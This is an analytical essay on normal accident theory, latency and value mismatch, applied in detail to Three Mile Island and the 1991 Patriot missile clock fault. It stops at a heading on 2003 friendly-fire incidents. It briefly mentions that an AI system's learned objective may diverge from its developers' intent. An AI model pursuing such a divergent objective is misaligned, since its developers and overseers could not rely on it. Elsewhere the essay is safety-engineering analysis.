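# Latency, tight coupling and value mismatch as causes of accidents in complex systems and advanced AI

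## Coupling, latency and value mismatch explained

A normal accident, or system accident, arises when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that systems with both hidden links between their parts and little slack will sooner or later have a serious accident, however competent and careful the people who build and run them are. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from MIT, however, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic".

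Several researchers have since asked whether Perrow's answer also applies to artificial intelligence. Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, thought such an accident in AI was only a matter of time. Seven cases, from Three Mile Island to AI agents in 2026, can help test whether the answer applies. We examine three possible sources of failure in them: coupling that leaves no slack to absorb a fault, latency that lets harm spread before a response takes effect, and a mismatch between what designers and operators want or assume. An operator here is whoever runs a system in use, whether a control-room crew, a pilot or a company that deploys an AI model.

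### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment may be faulty. Engineers therefore add safeguards such as alarms, buffers and back-up parts, which deal with most single failures. Trouble starts when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that designers didn't foresee and training didn't cover.

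How likely failures are to interact unexpectedly depends on whether the interactions in a system are linear or complex. In an assembly line, which is linear, a breakdown in the middle holds up the stations after it but will not interact unexpectedly with another breakdown near the end. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot directly see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault can show up far from where it began. Perrow's other marks of complexity include feedback loops, parts that sit close together, and instruments that give only indirect information about the system. Even a system with many parts can be linear if the parts follow one another in a simple sequence.

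In the definition that Maas quotes from Perrow's book, tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that what happens in one directly affects the other. A tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method achieves the goal. Designers have to build in any buffers or substitutes in advance, whereas people can improvise them in a loosely coupled system. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. Many health-care organisations are complex, but by that standard only hospitals are tightly coupled.

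Perrow combined the two dimensions in a chart. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Most manufacturing is at the bottom left, since its steps are easy to follow and half-finished goods can wait. Rail transport is at the top left because trains that share a track cannot steer round one another, but the staff can usually understand what a given failure will do. Universities are at the bottom right. Their parts interact in unexpected ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Nuclear plants are at the top right, where Perrow expects normal accidents. Complex interactions make failures there hard to understand, and tight coupling spreads them before anyone has understood them.

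The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. A fast, invariable process needs central control, because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Puzzling interactions of small faults need people on the spot who are free to use their judgement. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. He thought a system's place on the chart could change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the earlier piston engine.

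Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it is an inescapable part of the system, although it may be very rare. Component-failure accidents, in which a part, a procedure or a person fails in a way that somebody could have prevented, are far more common. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers might learn from earlier disasters, explains that normal accidents come as a surprise because designers who had foreseen the behaviour would probably have redesigned the system to remove it.

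Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, applied the term "normal accident" strictly, to cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe but the combination of complexity and coupling still causes the system to fail. He therefore excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which he attributed to management failures that complexity and coupling had only aided. Others use the term more loosely. Bianchi and colleagues describe Chernobyl as having unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. The difference matters for later cases because finding complexity and tight coupling in a failed system is not enough to show that its accident was normal. Investigators also need to ask whether ordinary care would have prevented it.

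### Two meanings of latency

Complexity and coupling are lasting properties of a system. The commentary *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that such properties cannot produce an accident without an event to set it off. Latency can refer to two different things here. A latent fault is a flaw that is present before the event but has no effect until other conditions trigger it. Response latency is the time that people or machines then need to notice a fault, understand it and act on it.

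Suppose a pump fills a water tank on the roof of an office block, and a float switch is meant to stop the pump when the tank is full. The switch seized up two years ago, but nobody knows because the caretaker has always turned the pump off by hand. The seized switch is a latent fault. One evening the caretaker forgets, the tank overflows, and the caretaker takes sixteen minutes to shut the valve. Those sixteen minutes are the response latency. The two problems need separate remedies, because a faster response would not reveal the next seized switch and inspections would not make the caretaker any faster.

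The idea of the latent fault owes most to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), Reason distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate bad effect and generally come from people at the front line, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may not appear for a long time. They tend to come from people far from the controls, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason compared them to "resident pathogens", which the body carries without illness until it comes under some outside stress.

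Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote of latent *conditions* instead, and added that the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be. AHRQ's glossary entry *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* gives a hospital example. Someone programs an intravenous pump wrongly, which is the active failure. The latent condition is that the hospital uses several types of pump, which makes such slips more likely, though each purchase may have been sensible. The term "latent fault" covers conditions of this kind as well as defects, such as a worn part or an error in a line of code.

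Reason cited figures to support shifting attention away from front-line operators. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. By Reason's reckoning at least 92% of these were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. The data cover one industry over two years, and the events were mostly not disasters, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to other fields. They do show how much an inquiry can miss if it examines only what the operators did.

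Reason links latent faults to Perrow's dimensions, arguing that the more complex, tightly coupled and opaque a system is, the more latent faults it will contain. Layers of defence protect against single failures, but they add to the problem by making the system more opaque to its operators. Simple systems are not necessarily safer, because they have fewer defences and so fewer faults can cause an accident.

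Reason acknowledged that the idea of latent failures would be of little value if people could identify them only after an accident. Perrow raised a similar doubt about accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble. People who study accidents cannot avoid this problem altogether, but they can at least ask whether anyone had noticed the fault, or could have, before the accident.

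### The time margin

Tight coupling and response latency meet in a simple race. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) describes tight coupling as a condition in which operators have very little time to diagnose a failure before the harm spreads to other parts of the system. To compare cases as different as a reactor and a stock exchange, it is useful to have a measure of how much time there was:

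time margin = time to harm − (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act)

Timing starts when the fault takes effect. For a latent fault, that is when it is triggered, not when the flaw was introduced. Time to diagnose includes the time to decide what to do. The sum in brackets is the response latency. If the margin is negative, the response comes too late, however competent the people are. The formula was made to assess the cases that follow and does not come from Perrow.

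Suppose water from the tank on the roof reaches the building's main switchboard 20 minutes after the pump should have stopped. A damp alarm sounds after 4 minutes. The caretaker needs 7 minutes to work out where the water is coming from and another 5 to climb to the roof and close the valve. The margin is 20 − (4 + 7 + 5), or 4 minutes, and the switchboard survives. The owner then buys a more powerful pump, and the water now reaches the switchboard in 10 minutes. The alarm and the caretaker still take 16 minutes in total, so the margin falls to minus 6 minutes.

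In the sum, coupling affects the time to harm, and complexity affects the terms in brackets. An overflow pipe that held the water back for another 15 minutes would be a form of slack and would lengthen the time to harm by that amount. If the alarm panel showed the same light for an overflowing tank and a burst pipe, the caretaker might need 12 minutes to diagnose the problem instead of 7. With the old pump, the margin would then be minus 1 minute.

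Engineers already use similar measures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a method for analysing human error that divides a response into much the same stages: a delay until the plant gives the crew a cue, a period of detection, diagnosis and decision, and the time to carry out the action. The NRC calculates the margin as the spare time (the time available minus the time required) divided by the time required. For actions that follow a written procedure, analysts may assume there is enough time if the margin is 100% or more. Below that, they must either assume that the crew will fail or justify the smaller margin. The caretaker with the old pump has 16 minutes from the alarm and needs 12, a margin of 33%, which a nuclear analyst could not accept without justification.

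The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record definitively when the fault occurs, but must rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. Measuring the time to harm in most accidents will involve the same subjective judgement.

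According to the NRC, people also tend to underestimate how long complex tasks will take, because they dwell on the favourable aspects of a scenario. Interruptions can add 30 to 100% to the time a task takes, depending on the task, even without counting the interruption itself. A phone call in the middle of the caretaker's diagnosis could therefore turn 7 minutes into about 9 to 14, and the upper end of that range would more than use up the 4-minute margin. Even a positive margin doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since people may use the time to do the wrong thing.

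### Value mismatch and assumption mismatch

Having time to act does not help if the people who could act do not want to, or if the system is in a situation its designers did not have in mind. A value mismatch is a difference between the goals, or the ranking of goals, that designers build into a system and those of its operators. An assumption mismatch is a difference between how designers expect people to use a system and how people do use it, which can exist even when designers and users want the same thing.

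An assumption mismatch and a value mismatch can look identical from the outside. Suppose an architect gives a care home's fire door a strong spring so that it always closes and holds back smoke, but the staff wedge it open. The architect may have pictured a quiet corridor, when in fact the staff push a trolley through every few minutes and cannot hold the door at the same time. This is an assumption mismatch, because everyone wants the residents to be safe from smoke and the architect was wrong about the corridor. It is a value mismatch if the staff can manage the door easily and know what it is for, but wedge it open because they care more about finishing their rounds quickly than about a small risk of fire, while the architect had the opposite priority.

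One test is to imagine that each side learned everything the other knew about the system and its use. If they would then agree on what to do, the mismatch was in their assumptions, and the remedy is to watch how people work and change the design to fit. If they would still disagree, the mismatch was in their values, and somebody has to decide whose priorities prevail. A magnetic catch that releases the door when the alarm sounds might let the care home avoid that argument, but the two sides' priorities would still differ. Accidents often involve both kinds of mismatch. Direct evidence of what people wanted is rare, so it is best to look at what they did after they were warned.

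Reason's work helps to explain why priorities drift apart. Every organisation has to divide its resources between production and safety, which are compatible in the long run but compete in the short run. Reason argues that production tends to win partly because money spent on it has a fairly certain return. News about output is also quick and clear, whereas news about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, and may only become compelling after a serious accident. His examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew was overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing it to keep to a strict schedule for docking at Dover.

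Perrow's theory does not require mismatched values. He writes that the purest system accident happens without production pressures and without anyone involved doing anything seriously wrong. But pressure makes small failures more likely, which gives them more opportunities to interact. He also credits the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear forces, with showing how the interests of groups inside an organisation can defeat training and prevent people from learning from accidents. Maas expects similar conflicts among those who design, train and operate AI systems. With AI, there may also be a mismatch between the system's learned objective, meaning what it in effect pursues after training, and what its developers intended.

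### Questions for each case

A general resemblance is not enough to call an accident "normal" in Perrow's sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that applying Perrow to a given AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". The same five questions should produce such an account for either a reactor or an AI agent.

1. What was coupled? The answer should name the parts that had no slack between them, and establish whether the operators could see the connection.
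2. What was the time margin? Where the record gives no firm time to harm, a range is better than a single figure, and sometimes only the sign of the margin will be clear.
3. What lay dormant? This includes how long the fault had been there, what finally triggered it, and whether anyone had come across it earlier.
4. Who wanted or assumed what? Designers, managers and operators may each need a separate answer.
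5. What stopped the damage? It may have been a safeguard, a person who saw the problem afresh, or luck. When the Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded in 1974 it devastated part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, and, as Perrow notes, few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

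## Three Mile Island, 1979

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. The plant had automatic equipment for this kind of fault, and at first most of it worked. Less than three hours later, up to two-thirds of the reactor core was above the water and the fuel was breaking up. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the operating staff had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, although it also faulted their training, the equipment and the regulator. Perrow (1981) argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that nobody could have prevented the accident.

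Water in the reactor's main circuit flowed through the core and carried heat to the steam generators. High pressure kept this water from boiling. In the steam generators, the heat boiled water from a separate circuit, called the feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. The operators controlled the pressure in the main circuit with the pressurizer, a connected tank that held a cushion of steam above its water. The tank had a relief valve on top, with a block valve behind it that the operators could shut if the relief valve failed. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the crew judged it by the level in the pressurizer.

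### The first eight minutes

The accident probably began in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, where a maintenance crew was clearing a clogged pipe. Water had leaked into the air lines that operated the valves there. The valves closed, and the feedwater pumps stopped. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the utility, Metropolitan Edison, had not fixed the problem.

The turbine shut down within two seconds. Since the steam generators were no longer removing enough heat, the water in the main circuit expanded and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The radioactive material in the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as the reactor had before, and the plant had to remove it.

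At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The crew took this to mean that the valve was shut.

Three emergency feedwater pumps had meanwhile started automatically, and an operator saw them running, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water out of the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier. They may have forgotten to reopen them, or somebody may have closed them again by mistake. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the valves closed and opened them. The delay did not significantly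 affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion as the crew tried to understand the larger problem.

Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered the high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the main circuit. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he had thought the circuit was about to fill completely.

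The reactor was losing water through the relief valve. At five and a half minutes the remaining water reached boiling point, and steam bubbles pushed water out of the core and up into the pressurizer. The gauge that the crew relied on rose because the core was emptying, and the crew responded by draining off still more water.

### The next two hours

Signs of a leak soon appeared. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was also far hotter than it should have been with the valve closed. Shift supervisor William Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F, while the plant's records show up to 285°F. One of the utility's procedures called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe had already been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and Zewe assumed that the extra heat was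 left over from the valve's brief opening at the start of the accident.

Shortly after 5:00 the four large pumps that drove water through the core began to shake, because they were now pumping steam as well. The operators feared the shaking would break the pumps and had switched off all four by 5:41. By about 6:00 some of the fuel rods had burst. Around then, four managers and engineers discussed the plant by telephone, and Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone closed it at 6:22. Rogers's question may have prompted this, but Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and another time said the crew could think of nothing else to try.

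The time margin can be worked out roughly from these times. The clock starts when the relief valve sticks, and harm begins when the first rods burst, about 120 minutes later. Suppose that the sump alarm, at about 10 minutes, counts as detection, and allow one minute for closing the block valve. Diagnosis then took the remaining 131 minutes before 6:22:

120 − (10 + 131 + 1) = −22 minutes

Even that figure makes the response look faster than it was, because closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. The crew did not restore full injection flow until about 7:20. Measured to that point, the margin was about minus 80 minutes.

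The crew shortened the time to harm by reducing the injection and draining the circuit. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone. The injection had started automatically within two minutes. The operators had ample time to leave it running or to close a valve, but they spent nearly all of that time working from a wrong diagnosis.

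The physical barriers limited the harm to people outside. The Commission estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, but that only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment. About 7.5 million curies stayed in the main circuit.

### Why the crew cut the water

A circuit that has filled completely has "gone solid". It has no steam cushion, so its pressure is hard to control, and it may suffer damage. Perrow adds that restarting such a plant takes a long time, during which the utility has to buy electricity instead of selling it. Operators had learned to keep the circuit from going solid, and the gauge they trusted indicated that it was about to. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve gave them little help because, as the Commission noted, it did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed the block valve.

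The control room made it hard for the operators to reassess the problem. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A supervisor testified to the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit, even during normal operation. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

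A crew at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same builder, had already made the same decision on 24 September 1977. The relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut the injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Five licensed operators were involved and none objected. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, before any damage. If the crew at Three Mile Island had closed theirs as quickly, the margin there would have been about plus 100 minutes.

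Derivan traces the decision to the rule against going solid, which was correct for the leaks it was meant to cover. If a pipe full of water breaks, pressure and pressurizer level fall together, and a recovering level means the circuit is refilling. If the leak is in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, pressure falls while the level rises. Babcock & Wilcox did not understand this case, so it did not train operators for it. Yet it stressed the rule so heavily that candidates who did not apply it failed the company's certification exam.

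Derivan has a stake in the matter because he made the same choice. He also admits he is speculating when he suggests that investigators played down the company's ignorance because a lawsuit was coming. But an internal memo from November 1977 supports him. Walters, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote it after talking to the training department, and said that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly for the way they were trained. Walters also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak.

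In practice, the training prioritized avoiding an overfilled pressurizer over keeping the core covered. This was mainly an assumption mismatch, though it resembles a value mismatch. Nobody at either plant would have chosen a dry core over a full pressurizer, and anyone who had known where the water was would have left the pumps on. The builder's assumption about how leaks behave had become a rule, and the operators could not tell that it did not hold in their situation.

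### The warning that stayed with the experts

Walters was answering a memo of 1 November 1977 from a colleague, Kelly, who had looked into the Davis-Besse incident. Kelly wrote that the crew had stopped the injection when the level recovered, without considering the pressure, and suggested guidelines for operators. Derivan found the memo too tentative, because Kelly asked for "thoughts" and did not point out that the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected.

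More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity supplier, analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell, and the analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. According to the Kemeny Commission, no utility was notified of the correct action before the accident.

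At Babcock & Wilcox, the proposal for new instructions stalled between the engineers and the customer service division. Perrow recounts that the engineers were worried about damage to the core, while some experts feared that leaving the injection on would make the circuit go solid. The customer division was used to watching for anything that might interrupt a plant's output. Its manager later denied that communication had failed, saying that the matter had low priority compared with the work required by new NRC safety standards. The two sides may have had different values, since they had different responsibilities, but they also disagreed about the physics.

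Perrow counts at least 11 earlier failures of this type of relief valve at other plants, and one at Three Mile Island's own Unit 2. After that failure the utility installed the lamp as a safety measure, but it introduced a latent fault by choosing the cheaper arrangement, which showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

### What Perrow drew from the accident

In his book Perrow summed up the case in a sentence that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He was objecting to how investigators find mistakes, not denying that the crew had made any. Operators often depart from procedure without harm, and nobody records those departures as successes. When an accident follows, investigators call the same sort of departure an "error" and examine the operators more closely than the procedures.

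Consultants from the Essex Corporation supported this view at the time, reporting to the NRC that the human errors came from inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. An account from the National Academies, by contrast, lists "poorly trained or incompetent operators" among the causes, along with awkward machinery and a regulatory process that had made management complacent.

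Perrow also argued that safety devices add to the complexity that makes accidents hard to follow. Apart from the lamp and the alarms, he cites the backup system for cooling the reactor with water from the auxiliary building. Staff did not trust it because it might leak, and their distrust contributed to a decision to release radioactive gas. He also mentions a Babcock & Wilcox official who was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core because he thought it would create other problems. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan is a clearer example. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recount how a piece of zirconium, added as an extra safety feature, broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

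The accident also bears on Perrow's dilemma, that tight coupling calls for central control and complexity for local discretion. The crew at Three Mile Island obeyed the central rule against going solid, which was wrong for the situation, and used their own judgement to discount the central rule about closing the block valve when the pipe was hot, which was right. An instruction simply to follow the procedure, or simply to trust the people on the spot, would not have been sufficient.

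Perrow found that the plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to other plants, the builder and the regulator, so a warning in Ohio had no effect in Pennsylvania. Tighter links would have carried that warning, along with a great many others. Utilities were already sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. After the accident, operators were told to keep the injection running. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the experts then moved the rule back towards the old one.

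### Can good organisation prevent such accidents?

Researchers led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts thought that some organisations had already escaped the dilemma. They studied US air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, utility grid management and firefighting teams, and called these high reliability organisations because of their long records of safe operation in dangerous work. They argued that leaders in these organisations put safety first, workers look for small failures before they grow, and authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Front-line staff may even set aside a foolish rule in a crisis. In the researchers' view, central control and local discretion could be compatible if people shared the same goals and had enough practice.

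Three Mile Island lacked some of these habits. An operator had complained to his superiors about the control room's faults after an incident in April 1978, and the Commission found that the utility took no corrective action. Managers anxious to find small failures might have acted on his complaint. But this does not establish whether an organisation with good habits could run the kind of system Perrow described indefinitely without a serious accident.

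The counterexamples do not settle the dispute either, because those systems may not be both interactively complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow's theory requires. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors that hardly interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and a co-author themselves reported that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. Leveson and colleagues conclude that such cases seem to support Perrow. They add that putting safety first is easy for an organisation whose main purpose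 is safety, but much harder for one that exists to sell electricity.

Nuclear weapons would be a harder test of the two theories. Scott Sagan compared them against the record of near misses in the US nuclear forces. He is usually placed on Perrow's side, partly because he showed that backup systems can create new ways to fail. But Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked. No weapon has detonated by accident, and neither theory specifies how many near misses, or how many years without a disaster, would count against it.

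### Objections to the theory itself

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins blamed this on the theory's poorly defined concepts. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objected that they leave it unclear which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few in any case. Some of Perrow's followers had tried to widen the theory by adding power and group interests, but Hopkins thought they had replaced it instead. In *Issues in safety science*, he also listed the rival school's high reliability theory among the field's problematic theories.

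Perrow had conceded part of this in his book, in a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote. He admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart would match the accident record because he had based it on that record. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and said that others would have to test his scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

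Leveson and colleagues compared the chart with accident rates and found a poor match. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but have a very low accident rate. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow had placed manufacturing in a safe corner, and they cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous forms of it, though this is a weak example because Perrow himself treated toxic chemicals as a high-risk field. More importantly, total accident rates are not a fair test, because Perrow accepted that most accidents are ordinary component failures and made his claim only about the rare ones in which failures interact. A fair test would count those rare accidents separately, which raises Hopkins's problem of definition again.

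Leveson and her colleagues' more damaging argument is that complexity and coupling are features of particular designs and engineers can change them, so it makes no sense to call accidents normal for a whole industry. Perrow's own evidence supports this. He reported that the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox plant could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs. After the accident, the company changed its plants so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them less dependent on the relief valve. This reduced the coupling without adding another layer of backup.

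Perrow's pessimism rests largely on the failings of backup. Dulac and colleagues agree about those failings but don't draw the same conclusion. They consider duplicate parts and protective systems among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove the hazard, simplify the design or make a wrong action physically impossible, and several of these methods reduce complexity. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to use them, just as shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking. Perrow could reply that owners will resist simpler designs because they are usually less efficient. He would probably be right in many cases, but an accident that an owner could have avoided by accepting a less efficient design is not inevitable in the sense he intended.

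### Was it a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, concludes that Perrow's founding example was not a normal accident and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. This explanation takes the blame off the operators just as well as Perrow's does. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, describe the accident as an "exact replica" of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland.

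Perrow knew about Davis-Besse and argued that one mark of a normal accident is that its warnings make sense only in retrospect. Before the accident they are a few items among thousands, and investigators pick them out afterwards because they know where to look. This is persuasive about most of the alarms and about the hot pipe, which had been hot for weeks, but less so about the memos. The memos described a particular wrong action on a particular family of reactors, and they went to people with the authority to issue an instruction. Engineers or officials at three separate organisations had recognised the problem. The Commission added that, given the failure rates in a 1974 government study, an accident like this one "should have been expected" within the 400 reactor-years that the industry had completed.

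Perrow also replied that an instruction might not have helped, because the crew had to decide about the injection before they could know what sort of leak they had. But the panel showed the pressure, and a rule to keep the pumps running while it stayed low would have worked without a diagnosis. The later trouble at another plant shows that such a rule had drawbacks, but not that it would have failed at Three Mile Island.

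Perrow was right that several small faults combined to produce readings that made no sense to the crew. Experts from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, also found its behaviour mysterious. This complexity explains why the diagnosis took so long, but it did not make the accident inevitable. Three Mile Island also does not meet the strict definition of a "normal accident" that Perrow later adopted, which requires that everyone has tried very hard to play safe. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent its engineers' warning to every plant that used the equipment.

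## The Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Six batteries of the Patriot, the Army's mobile air defence system, protected the airfields and seaports there. None of them fired, according to *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, a report in the Los Angeles Times. Unlike the experts' warning before Three Mile Island, which never reached the plants, the Army's correction for the software fault had already been sent out, but it arrived in Dhahran the day after the strike.

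In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake, shooting down two friendly aircraft after the system reported enemy missiles.

### How a clock error hid the Scud

A Patriot radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer calculates a "range gate", the area where the object should appear next, and filters out everything outside it. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it is a Scud and can fire. The calculation depends on the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

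*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting from zero when the crew switched it on. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by one-tenth. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could hold only 24 bits of it. The lost digits made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

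3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated the error and the resulting shift for different running times. The last column is extrapolated from the 20% shift that Israeli forces measured after 8 hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
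| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once its gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, which was protecting Dhahran Air Base, had been running for over 100 hours. Its gate had shifted five times that far, so the Scud was outside it and the battery did not engage.

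The distances in the table are based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud in either case.

### A day late

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. They expected crews to move it often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in one place. Each restart set the clock back to zero, so the error would have stayed small. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions and ran them for days against missiles more than twice as fast as the targets the designers had planned for. The long running times triggered a latent fault that would have been harmless under the expected use.

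US commanders had portable recorders that could record the system's performance, but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data reached the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed nobody else ran a Patriot for eight hours or more at a time, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Officials had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

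The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February. The margin can be counted in days from the first report of the drift. The strike came 14 days after it. Diagnosing the problem and changing the software took 5 days, and delivery took another 10:

14 − (0 + 5 + 10) = −1 day

Installing new software also meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, so the fix took effect slightly later. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

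The crew could have removed the error without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The office could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figure by simple proportion, as GAO later did, but nobody there did. The warning of 21 February went out four days before the strike, at about the time Alpha Battery began its long run. If it had told crews to restart every few hours, they would have had several days to act on it.

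This was an assumption mismatch with little sign of a conflict over values, since the officials and the crews both wanted to hit Scuds. If the officials had known how long the crews were running the batteries, and the crews had known about the drift, they would surely have agreed to restart them.

### The aircraft shot down in 2003

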